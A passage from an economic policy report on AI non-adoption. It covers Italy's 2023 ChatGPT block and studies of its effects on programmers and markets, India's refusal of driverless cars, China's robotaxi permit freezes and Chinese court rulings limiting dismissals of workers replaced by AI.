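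A year later, the same two economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and covered four working days on each side of the block. Its new measure was whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which was true about 23 per cent of the time. It found no significant overall effect, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 per cent.

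The result changed mainly because the second paper's measure includes every ordinary contribution of code as well as releases. That measure would hardly move even if releases halved. The second paper therefore shows only that there was no general fall in work, and releases may still have fallen. A team that delayed a release for two days while it looked for a way around the block would produce both results.

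The 2024 paper also separates users by experience. Those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 8 per cent more likely to have a productive day without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time because they could not spot errors in ChatGPT's code. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They acknowledge that the chatbot may instead have been a distraction. Experienced users closed fewer "issues", the reported bugs and small tasks that make up much of a project's routine work.

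The paper tests ten outcomes in each of four groups, and a few of these 40 comparisons would look statistically significant by chance. After a correction for this, the rise in accepted changes among newer users remains clear, but their increase in output is borderline at best. The loss among experienced users narrowly misses the loosest of the usual thresholds for significance.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. The study tracked 88,022 open-source software developers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks that included the whole block. The total number of new projects, code contributions and proposed changes fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy while ChatGPT was unavailable. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the others. Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer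 new programming languages, though that estimate is less certain.

Bonabi and colleagues think that the 2024 paper missed these effects because it covered so few days. That cannot be the whole explanation, since their own weekly figures show the largest fall, about 8 per cent, in the first week, when the other study found none. The studies also differ in how they define a beginner, which countries they use for comparison, and whether they measure how much people did or only whether they did anything. Nobody can say whether the block helped or hurt beginners until someone applies both methods to the same data. Both studies put the overall effect far below the 50 per cent of the first headline. But ChatGPT was much worse at programming in 2023 than current models are, and a similar block today would probably do more harm.

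### Getting round the block

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country by sending their traffic through a server there. They could also use Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared interest in these tools with that in a "synthetic" Italy, built from other European Union countries whose figures had followed Italy's before the block. Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the expected level on Google's relative scale on the first working day, and about 21 points above it on average over the week. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly 9 per cent.

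Searches show interest in VPNs, but nobody has counted how many Italians used one to get back to ChatGPT. Although many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, any bypassing makes the measured effects too small, because some of the programmers counted as blocked still had access. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. That assumption is doubtful because VPN searches peaked on the first working day.

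Switching to a rival product was harder. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. Copilot was available for a fee. If many programmers had switched to it, the block should have hurt less in the programming languages Copilot supports, but it did not.

Bypassing the block also makes the leakage rate harder to interpret. Suppose the block removed 100 hours of recorded use in Italy and 40 of them reappeared under foreign IP addresses. The measured leakage rate would be 0.4, but the users, and any risk to them, would still be in Italy. The order was meant to protect Italians' data, yet a user in Milan with a French IP address was still sending personal data to OpenAI.

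### Share prices and analysts

Investors seem to have taken the block more seriously than programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in the European Union and Britain of similar industry, size and profitability. They classed companies in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI, because ChatGPT could do or assist with much of their work. During the block, the highly exposed Italian companies underperformed by about 9 per cent.

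In the matched sample, exposed companies outside Italy did about 4.7 per cent better than less exposed ones, while exposed companies in Italy did about 4 per cent worse. The gap of 8.7 per cent is the sum of these two differences, not a fall in share prices, and more than half of it consists of gains abroad that the Italian companies missed. Smaller and younger companies suffered more than large, established ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction, perhaps because the block protected some older companies from new competitors.

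A month without ChatGPT could not by itself have caused a 9 per cent loss in share value. A company that trades at 15 times its annual profit is worth 180 months of profit, so losing an entire month's profit should have lowered its share price by about 0.6 per cent. A 9 per cent loss corresponds to about 16 months of profit. Either investors feared something longer-lasting, such as repeated bans or stricter rules, or something other than the block was moving the prices.

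Bertomeu and colleagues favour the first explanation and note that the exposed shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. But its return would not have closed a gap with an unrelated cause either. They did find similar results when they used only British companies for comparison, and no such gap after earlier bad news for Italy, when the outlook for its credit rating was lowered in August 2022. However, their estimates give large companies more weight, so a few companies could strongly affect the result. The gap is reasonable evidence that investors were worried, but it does not measure lasting harm, which would have to appear later in the companies' sales, profits or hiring.

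The evidence about financial analysts is stronger, because it compares people who were studying the same company. Italian companies have analysts in Italy, who lost ChatGPT, and analysts abroad, who kept it, and any bad news about a company affects both groups. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 177 analysts and 112 companies and found that the analysts in Italy became about 11 per cent less likely to issue a forecast in the month of the block. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that analysts in Italy showed fewer signs of AI use in their writing during the block and that forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which people offered to buy and sell Italian shares also widened, a sign that traders had less information. The abstract of the journal version no longer mentions the 9 per cent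 figure.

### DeepSeek and models that anyone can copy

Italy blocked a second chatbot, DeepSeek, made by the Chinese company of the same name, on 30 January 2025 (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI had offered to cooperate within days of the order against ChatGPT, but DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Other governments chose narrower restrictions. South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads of the app from February to April 2025 but did not cut off existing users. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government work but let private citizens use it.

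ChatGPT's model ran only on servers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could cut off access from Italy. DeepSeek's main model, R1, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. It was released ten days before Italy blocked DeepSeek. The full model has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes of memory if each takes up one byte. That is far too much for a laptop, but a company with a powerful server can run it, and smaller versions run on ordinary computers. Cloud companies outside China can also host the model and sell access to it.

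Whether such a block works therefore depends on its purpose. It can remove the official app from app stores and reduce the flow of personal data to China, and a copy of the model on an Italian server sends no data to DeepSeek. That achieves most of what a privacy regulator wants. A block would do much less for a government that wanted to protect jobs or keep a dangerous ability out of the country, because the model can do the same work wherever it runs. That government would have to regulate use instead, for example by forbidding employers to give certain tasks to AI, and then inspect workplaces.

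### What a single month can reveal

Losing Italian customers can hardly have slowed OpenAI. If Italy had provided 2 per cent of its revenue, the share assumed for a small country in the earlier calculation, a one-month ban would have delayed its next models by about seven hours. The studies show that people turned to VPNs, but they do not show whether a lasting ban would drive work abroad, because four weeks is too short for a company to move an office or a research team.

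The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, warned at the time that Italy would fall behind other European countries. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers' average productivity was back at its earlier level once ChatGPT returned, so any setback for them was brief. A ban of several years might do more damage, especially if people learn fewer new skills without AI, or less if they find substitutes, but one month of data is too little to tell which.

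Italy had more influence over OpenAI than its size as a customer would suggest. Before the month ended, the French, Spanish and German authorities had also announced investigations, so OpenAI had reason to fear losing much of Europe. Italy's conditions were also cheap to meet, since they mostly called for notices, forms and a few settings. If Italy had demanded something expensive, such as retraining the model without Italians' personal data, OpenAI might well have stayed away.

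## Driverless cars: India's refusal and China's pauses

Italy's block of ChatGPT was too short to show whether refusing a technology sends work abroad. India has refused to allow driverless cars for more than nine years, mainly, its government says, to protect drivers' jobs. China is competing with the United States to lead the driverless car industry, but it has twice stopped issuing new permits, reportedly because of concerns about jobs in 2024 and safety in 2026. Both pauses ended within months.

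### Nine years of ministerial statements

In July 2017 India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said the government would not allow driverless cars because a country with unemployment could not have a technology that took people's jobs. But MyJoyOnline reports that he also said India might be unable to ignore the technology "some years down the line". Inc42's *Driverless Cars Not A Necessity At Present, Electric Vehicles More Essential* reports that he later said India might try it as an experiment.

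Gadkari's position then hardened. *Won't allow driverless cars in India* (Business Standard, 2019) reports his promise to keep them out "till I am there". In December 2023 he said he would "never" allow them (Murali, 2023, *Government will never allow driverless cars in India, Gadkari says*), and he repeated the refusal in September 2025. A year later the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, took a softer line. *Autonomous Driving Less Relevant to India, But Its Technology can Improve Safety* (Nakhwa, Murali and Chaturvedi, 2026) quotes him as saying that India does not really need autonomous driving because "we have enough chauffeurs". He wanted carmakers to use the same cameras to make ordinary cars safer.

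Gadkari's figure for the number of jobs at stake has varied. In 2019 he spoke of 4 million drivers, a shortage of 2.5 million more, and 10 million people whose jobs he would not let anyone take. In 2025 he put the figure at 7 to 8 million, according to Jha (2025), in *Transport Minister Nitin Gadkari Says He Won't Allow Driverless Cars In India*. PRS India's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing for legislators, uses India's official 2022–23 labour survey and arrives at a higher number. It counts about 15 million commercial drivers of two-, three- and four-wheeled vehicles, or 3 per cent of the workforce. Truck and bus drivers make up another 1 per cent, which brings the total to roughly 20 million. That total includes motorcycle and auto-rickshaw drivers, whom driverless cars threaten less directly than they do taxi drivers.

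The shortage of drivers seems to weaken Gadkari's argument, since driverless trucks could fill vacancies without putting anyone out of work. Gadkari thought unemployed people should fill them instead. In 2017, he put the shortage at 2.2 million drivers and announced 100 centres to train 500,000 over five years, according to Dezeen's *India will ban self-driving cars to protect jobs*.

India appears to have no binding rule against driverless cars, only these statements. An expert quoted in The Week's *Experts stress on govt framing comprehensive framework for operation of autonomous vehicles* (2025) said that no specific law governs their use and that the Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 does not directly address them. PRS India lists registration, licensing, insurance and liability among the matters on which the law may need to change. A company wanting to run driverless taxis would therefore have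 no settled way to register or insure them. The government can maintain this refusal by doing nothing. A new minister could drop it without repealing anything, but would still have to write the missing rules.

India has begun some of the groundwork for self-driving cars. In June 2026 the government stopped requiring licences for the radio spectrum that car radar uses, which should help such cars, according to Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology*. *India Drafts Mandatory Cybersecurity, Software-Update Rules for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Abidi, 2026) describes cybersecurity rules that Gadkari's ministry proposed the same month. Their earliest deadlines are for vehicles with Level 3 automation or higher. Level 3 vehicles drive themselves but need a driver ready to take over, while Level 4 vehicles, which include robotaxis, need no driver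 within a defined area. The expert in The Week said that India aims to introduce both levels in selected areas and on controlled routes by 2040, so India's refusal may turn out to be a long delay.

### Jobs, road deaths and a missing industry

The argument for the policy is that drivers would struggle to find other work. Jha cites unemployment of around 10 per cent among people aged 15 to 29 in 2022–23 and the few alternatives in the informal economy, where many drivers work. Drivers' wages support local shops and services, so a sudden loss of driving jobs would affect other workers too.

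India also had less to gain from driverless taxis than richer countries did. In *Does It Make Sense For India To Ban Driverless Cars?* (2017), Fulton, Shastry and Pai estimated that the driver accounted for about 20 per cent of the cost of a taxi ride in India, against half or more in the United States. Removing the driver from a ride that costs 100 rupees would therefore save 20 rupees, and the ride would become cheaper only if sensors, software and remote supervision added less than that. In the United States, they could add half the original cost of the ride and the company would still break even. Fulton and colleagues expected this difference to shrink as Indian wages rose. They also warned that cheap solo rides could draw passengers away from buses and shared rickshaws and make traffic worse, and suggested that India wait and see.

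The main argument against the policy is that human drivers kill many people. India had 461,312 road accidents in 2022, in which 168,491 people died, and PRS India reports that 73 per cent of that year's accidents involved speeding. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reported that in 22 million driverless miles its cars had 73 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo's figures are its own and come from American roads. On Indian roads, trucks share space with bicycles and bullock carts, and drivers often ignore lanes, so a system trained elsewhere may do worse there.

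Suppose driverless vehicles took over 1 per cent of every kind of driving in India and cut deaths from that driving by the same 73 per cent. By a rough calculation, about 1,200 fewer people would die each year, and about 200,000 of the 20 million commercial drivers would lose their work. Some of those drivers would find other jobs, while lives would continue to be saved every year. In 2017 this choice was mostly hypothetical, because no company had a robotaxi ready for Indian streets. As the technology improves, more people are likely to die because of the refusal.

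The policy may also have kept India from building a driverless-car industry, though nobody has measured the loss. Tata and Mahindra sell cars with driver assistance, and start-ups such as Minus Zero and Swaayatt Robots are working on full autonomy, as Bhattacharya reports. India has refused to allow the use of driverless cars but has not restricted their development. But because accidents are rare, a company must drive a very large number of kilometres to prove that its cars are safe, and Indian companies have no driverless service at home in which to do so. If India later allows driverless cars, it may have to buy them from Chinese or American companies that have already built up this driving record.

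### China's freezes over jobs and over safety

By the summer of 2024 the Chinese technology company Baidu was running more than 500 robotaxis in Wuhan, a city with an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) describes a ride of almost 10 kilometres that cost about 14 yuan, or two dollars, after a discount of almost 26 yuan. Drivers were therefore competing with subsidised fares, which analysts at JPMorgan Chase thought commercially unviable. Taxi drivers petitioned the city to limit the service. One taxi company complained in a letter that four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*.

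Regulators responded by freezing new approvals. The Edge Singapore's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* says that the freeze began in late 2024 to calm public concern about jobs, and that permits resumed in early 2025. Caixin Global (2025) describes a six-month "cooling-off period" that was over by the end of December 2024, which would put its start closer to the protests. It also mentions that officials were hesitant after an incident in Wuhan, so jobs may not have been the only motive. The freeze ended with new local rules for robotaxis, which took effect in Wuhan in March 2025. Separately, Chinese courts have limited employers' freedom to dismiss workers replaced by AI.

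The second freeze followed a breakdown in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). In April the authorities suspended new Level 4 permits nationwide, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan. Its competitors kept their existing services, including Pony AI's in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

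China gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Residents of Wuhan had been filming Baidu's cars back on the streets since early July. Almost everything known about the 2026 decisions to freeze and resume permits comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, because the ministries did not comment.

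Public anger about jobs may have made the second freeze easier to impose, but officials asked for safety measures, telling cities to review their robotaxi operations and improve monitoring. A safety freeze can end once inspectors are satisfied, but a freeze to protect jobs has no such end point, because robotaxis threaten taxi drivers' jobs more as they improve. China nevertheless lifted its jobs freeze within months, while India's refusal continues. One likely reason is that China, unlike India, treats driverless cars as a strategic industry in which it must compete with the United States.

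### Whether robotaxis moved abroad

The dates of the main permits and agreements do not fit the idea that China's freezes pushed its companies abroad. If the freezes had done so, Chinese companies should have expanded abroad faster during them than before or after, and faster than Waymo, which faced no such freeze at home. The United Arab Emirates gave the Chinese company WeRide a national licence for self-driving vehicles in July 2023, before either freeze. WeRide and the American ride-hailing company Uber opened a service in Abu Dhabi in December 2024, during the first freeze, but they had announced their partnership in September.

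Companies made other deals between the freezes, when they could again get permits in China. Dubai's transport authority signed an agreement with Baidu in March 2025, and Singapore's chose services using WeRide's and Pony AI's vehicles for the Punggol district that September. Waymo also wanted to expand abroad, even though its home market was open, and announced in October 2025 that it would come to London.

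Chinese companies had other reasons to expand abroad. The Star reports that their low costs, and the fast production that China's electric vehicle industry makes possible, help them compete in foreign markets. The Edge Singapore notes that WeRide and Pony AI had not yet made a profit and needed heavy investment for their global plans. A freeze might still have made foreign cities more attractive, particularly if investors feared more freezes. But the 2026 freeze lasted only about three months, probably less time than a company needs to negotiate entry into a new country.

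There is better evidence that local rules influence where companies operate within a country. Wuhan became Baidu's largest testing ground partly because its officials were more relaxed than those elsewhere in China, according to Fortune's 2024 article. Inquirer counted at least 19 Chinese cities with robotaxi or robobus tests that year, so a company that met resistance in one could try others. Moving between Chinese cities is much easier than moving abroad, where a company needs new maps, partners and permits.

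India's refusal probably had almost no effect at home or abroad in its early years. No company ran robotaxis there in 2017, so none had a service to move, and the low cost of drivers would have deterred many companies even without Gadkari's statement. The effects may grow, because a company that could now run a profitable service in Delhi or Mumbai has to send its cars elsewhere.

The safety freeze raises a different concern for other countries, because a fault that stops 100 cars in Wuhan could also stop cars abroad that run similar software. If the Chinese review led Baidu to fix the fault, foreign passengers benefited too. But by late July neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the breakdown, so foreign regulators had no published findings to use when checking the cars on their own streets.

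### Jobs that foreign customers can automate

India can protect taxi drivers' jobs by keeping robotaxis out, because nobody can supply a ride across Delhi from another country. It has less control over call-centre work for companies abroad, which can replace Indian workers with AI without the Indian government's permission.

Suppose an American bank uses 100 call-centre workers in India, and AI becomes able to handle 40 per cent of the calls. If India allows the AI, about 60 workers keep their jobs. If India forbids it, the bank can run the AI at home and send the remaining calls to a country where people and software can work together. India could then lose all 100 jobs. In carbon leakage terms, India would be restricting supply while demand could still move elsewhere. Governments in the customers' countries could do more to protect these workers, for instance by giving callers a right to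 speak to a person.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, although the timing does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

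The Philippines, one of the main destinations for this work, has not followed the global trend. The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) that, according to the country's industry association, contact-centre and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both figures can be right, because rich countries may be sending some of their remaining calls to cheaper workers even as AI reduces the total. The association also counts back-office work such as accounting, and it has an interest in making its industry look healthy. Still, its figure suggests that a country can admit AI and keep gaining such jobs, at least for a time.

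India's IT-services companies, which write and maintain software for clients around the world, are exposed in the same way. The largest, Tata Consultancy Services, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI's productivity gains were the reason, so the cuts are weak evidence that AI is already replacing Indian programmers. A ban on AI would not have protected those jobs, because foreign clients could take their contracts to companies that use it.

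The industry's own history also counts against a ban. When Gadkari first refused driverless cars, Gaurav Pandhi of the opposition Congress party objected that Gadkari's party had said the same about computers when Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi wanted to introduce them in the 1980s. The comparison is weak for taxis, which serve local passengers whatever technology other countries use, but much stronger for software, because India could not have built its software export industry without computers.

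## China's limits on replacing workers with AI

Unlike India, which keeps out driverless cars to protect its drivers, China lets employers adopt AI but restricts how they may treat the workers it replaces. Courts in several cities have ruled against companies that dismissed employees because AI could do their work, and in October 2026 the central government urged companies to warn and help workers before large deployments. These measures don't count as non-adoption, but the case matters because China is trying to protect jobs while racing to lead in AI.

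### When circumstances change

A Chinese employer needs a legal ground to dismiss someone. Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law provides one when the "objective circumstances" behind a contract have changed so much that the two sides can no longer carry it out. The employer must first try to agree on new terms with the worker. If that fails, it can dismiss the worker with 30 days' notice or a month's pay, plus severance, as CBL Translations explains. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double the severance.

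The disputes over AI are about what counts as such a change. Guidance from Beijing's high court and labour arbitrators defines it as something neither the employer nor the worker could have foreseen when they signed the contract. According to Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025), typical examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production. Employers have some basis for a broader definition, because the former labour ministry's examples included restructuring and new business models. Courts have wide discretion to choose between the two.

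The Beijing case concerned a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009. In early 2024 his employer switched to automated collection using AI and abolished his department, and late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). Arbitrators and two courts ruled for Liu. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm, they reasoned that the company had chosen AI to stay competitive and that employers should foresee technological change, so dismissing Liu passed an ordinary business risk on to him. The company also failed to prove that it had tried to agree on a new contract with him, so it might have lost even if the arbitrators had accepted AI as a change in circumstances.

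### The quality checker in Hangzhou

The better-known case comes from Hangzhou, a technology centre in eastern China. A 35-year-old man, whom the court called Zhou, joined a technology company there in November 2022. He supervised checks on the accuracy of a language model's answers and earned 25,000 yuan a month, about $3,640.

When the company decided that the model could check its own output, it offered Zhou an ordinary post at 15,000 yuan, a 40 per cent pay cut. He refused, and the company dismissed him. Arbitrators awarded him just over 260,000 yuan, and he won again at trial and on appeal. DW (2026) dates the dispute to 2025, while other coverage places the company's decision in 2024.

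The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court gave two reasons for its ruling. The company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, not because it was closing a business or cutting losses. Its offer of another job was also unreasonable, because the pay was so much lower. A better offer might therefore have helped the company's defence.

In a third case, in Guangzhou, a company introduced AI drawing software, abolished its graphic designer posts and dismissed a designer surnamed Wei. Huxiu's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a legal analysis by Zhang Ying, reports that the appeal court faulted the company on two grounds. The company still employed designers of another kind, so it still needed design skills, and it had discussed only severance with Wei, without offering training or another post. From the three cases, Zhang concludes that an employer should be able to prove that the job is permanently gone,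 that it has tried retraining and transfers, and that its offer was reasonable.

### Why this is not a ban on AI layoffs

Foreign coverage often exaggerated these decisions into a national ban. The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* (2026) also described them as a protection that no Western country offers. The Hangzhou court encouraged the broad reading. *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports that the court separately said companies may not unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

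Each ruling binds only the employer and employee in that case, since Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's decisions as English or American courts often must. The Hangzhou court released its ruling in a set of "typical cases", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees* (2026). Such cases show other judges and employers how a court is likely to reason. But no statute yet settles whether new technology counts as a change in circumstances, so a court in another province could decide differently.

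The rulings also leave employers other legal ways to let workers go. Under Article 36, an employer and a worker can agree to end the contract, usually for a negotiated sum. Article 41 allows redundancies after a "major technological innovation" if the company still has too many staff after changing their contracts. It applies when a company cuts at least 20 people or a tenth of its workforce, and it requires the company to consult its staff and report its plan to the labour authorities first. An employer may therefore find it easier to justify replacing a whole department with AI than replacing one person.

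The contrast with the West holds for most of the United States, where an employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. It is weaker for Germany, where, according to DW, an employer replacing someone with AI must show that the job has permanently gone, that the business decision was reasonable and that the employee could not move to another post. These conditions closely resemble the ones Zhang draws from the Chinese cases.

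### Official targets for AI and for jobs

The national policy around the rulings mainly promotes AI. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI+" plan, which aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, the plan also called for officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. It also proposed adjusting how far factories automate.

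In June 2026 the State Council issued an employment plan for 2026 to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026). The council told officials to be cautious about policies that clearly reduce employment and to consider jobs when approving investment projects. It also ordered research into AI's effect on employment and a system to warn of job losses. Caixin reports that the authorities will track how many jobs AI creates and destroys, how widely companies use it and which skills they need. The government wants to keep the average annual urban unemployment rate below 5.5 per cent. Ouyang Jun, a professor quoted by Caixin, called the employment assessments a very significant signal but warned that they could conflict with other policy goals.

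The most specific measure is a State Council guidance document dated 16 October 2026 and published a week later. Phoenix's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026) carries the full text. Officials are to promote AI first in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs, and to be careful about the "scope, intensity and pace" of its use in labour-intensive industries. The document encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they tell affected workers before a large deployment and help them move to other work. When a project needs approval to enter a market and could eliminate many jobs, reviewers should assess that risk at the same time.

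This guidance creates no new legal duty for companies. Zhang points out that the State Council did not define large job losses, explain how to measure them or set any penalty. She expects ministries and local governments to turn the assessments into a practical compliance requirement within one to two years. *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026), a commentary in Beijing Daily, the capital's official newspaper, took a more relaxed view, saying the aim was to prepare workers earlier, not to slow AI down.

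### Whether companies adopted AI more slowly

AI adoption was rising quickly before most of these measures existed. The market research firm IDC found that the share of Chinese industrial enterprises saying they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025 (Chan and Fu, 2026, *Workers in China worry over being replaced*).

Official figures for 2026 are much lower but also show growth. *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports data from a state research centre for industrial information security. AI adoption in key manufacturing uses reached 34.2 per cent in the first half of the year, up 5.5 percentage points on the previous year. Only 10.6 per cent of larger manufacturers used large AI models to change how they worked.

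The gap between 47.5 and 10.6 per cent reflects different measures, as it is too wide to be a change over time. IDC reported what enterprises said about models and agents together, while the state centre counted larger manufacturers that had built large models into their business. A factory where a few engineers consult a chatbot might be included in IDC's figure but not in the state centre's. Joining the two series would wrongly show adoption collapsing in 2026, when the state centre's own series was still rising.

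Even the official increase is a poor test of the rulings' effects. The figures end in June, two months after the Hangzhou court publicised its decision and four months before the State Council's guidance. They also cover manufacturing, whereas Liu, Zhou and Wei did computer-based work. A better study would use difference-in-differences on office work, comparing changes at companies in cities whose courts had ruled with changes at similar companies elsewhere. But news of the rulings spread nationwide, so employers in the comparison cities may have changed their behaviour too.

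So far, there is no sign that AI adoption has slowed sharply. A small slowdown could easily go unnoticed, because nobody knows how fast adoption would have grown without the rulings.

### Employees who leave without being "replaced"

A company can try to avoid the rulings by giving another reason for a dismissal. Zhang warns that if an employer cites poor performance or a reorganisation, the court will mostly examine whether it followed the correct procedure. Zhou's employer admitted only during arbitration that AI had taken over his work. Employers who are honest about AI are therefore more likely to lose in court than those who disguise it. The same incentive could also weaken the government's new monitoring, because companies that hide AI's role in dismissals will probably not report it to officials.

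Companies can also shrink a team without abolishing any job. In Zhang's example, three people using AI do the work of ten. The job still exists, so a court has no abolished job to examine. The other seven may also leave one at a time, for different stated reasons.

The law protects employment contracts, which freelancers don't have. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half over the years. Du has found extra work, for now, training a translation model. In China's short-drama industry, the number of live-action series fell by about 75 per cent in a year as producers turned to AI. A producer that is cutting back can simply not hire actors and crew for the next series.

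Recent graduates are in a similar position, since the rulings cannot help people who were never hired. Urban unemployment is about 5 per cent overall, but roughly three times as high among people aged 16 to 24 who are not students. According to Huang's *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, about 70 per cent of unemployed young people are university graduates. When dismissing staff is expensive, employers have a reason to hire fewer people, particularly for work that AI may soon do.

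These figures suggest that companies may have shifted the cuts to graduates and freelancers, but they do not prove it. China's economy is weak, and NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) describes squeezed profits that would lead companies to cut costs anyway. Demand for some skills has also grown. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) cites the recruitment platform Maimai, which had almost nine times as many new AI-related job postings from January to July as a year earlier. To show that the rulings caused a hiring freeze, researchers would need to find that hiring fell most in jobs that AI can do and in places where courts had made dismissal harder.

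Ordinary layoffs have also continued. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that his boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human programmers. Two weeks later, the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. A cut of that size meets Article 41's size threshold, but the reporters do not say which legal route the company used.

### What the protection costs

The Next Web argues that employers who automate a job must now find comparable work for the person who held it, and that this is expensive. Zhou's case gives a rough idea of the cost. He was awarded double severance, about 260,000 yuan, so ordinary severance would have been about 130,000. Dismissing him lawfully without notice under Article 40(3) would have required another month's pay, for a total of about 155,000 yuan. The company therefore paid about 105,000 yuan, or 4.2 months of Zhou's salary, more than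 a lawful dismissal would have cost.

If the AI cost almost nothing to run, the company would recover that extra sum in a little over four months. If it cost half of Zhou's salary, that would take about eight and a half months. The company's disadvantage against an American competitor that owed no severance would be the whole 260,000 yuan, about ten months of Zhou's pay. These estimates leave out legal fees and the risk that a dismissed worker asks for the job back, which Chinese law allows. But the company would pay the compensation only once and keep saving money every month.

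The rulings are thus more likely to delay automation than to prevent it, and the delay should be longest in companies with many long-serving employees. A new company that starts with AI and a small staff has almost nobody to compensate. The rulings could move work from older companies to newer ones within China.

These limits should have even less effect on the race to build better models. The costs fall on companies that replace staff with AI, and a frontier developer can keep training models regardless of what its customers owe their former employees. Foreign companies can also use Chinese models to replace workers in countries whose courts offer no such protection. China's industry ministry counted more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of open-source large models worldwide by July 2026, according to Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026).

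### Whether social stability speeds adoption

Some Chinese economists expect protecting workers to help AI adoption. Zhang Jie of Renmin University, interviewed in Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), argues that workers can change industries and learn new skills if the technology spreads gradually, and that the Chinese state is strong enough to control the pace. A government that avoids sudden mass unemployment would face less pressure to stop AI altogether. The robotaxi permit freeze that followed complaints from Wuhan's taxi drivers suggests that this pressure exists.

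It is hard to show that China's recent measures have reduced hostility to AI. An analyst quoted by Chan and Fu sees far less hostility in China than elsewhere, but the government's promotion of AI may explain that just as well as court rulings do. Workers are still anxious, and many people are spending less because they fear losing their jobs. Compensation also doesn't guarantee a new career. Zhang Ying reports that Zhou had not found a comparable job more than a year later.

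So far China has not had to choose between protecting jobs and competing in the AI race, largely because its protections cost little and employers can get around them in many ways. The choice will be harder in industries with huge workforces. The online retailer JD.com announced in June 2026 that it would send 700,000 manual workers in batches to vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. Zhang Ying estimates the number of robot maintenance jobs at about 10,000, enough for roughly one in 70 of those workers. If officials make the job-risk assessments binding, they may have to slow the adoption of robots or accept that most of those workers will need jobs elsewhere.

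## China's refusal of American AI chips

Since August 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged or blocked purchases of American AI chips that Washington was willing to sell. Chinese companies want these chips, and the government wants China to lead in AI. It keeps out one foreign component so that Chinese buyers will turn to domestic ones and domestic producers can grow, a policy economists call import substitution. Brazil tried it with computers in the 1970s and 1980s.

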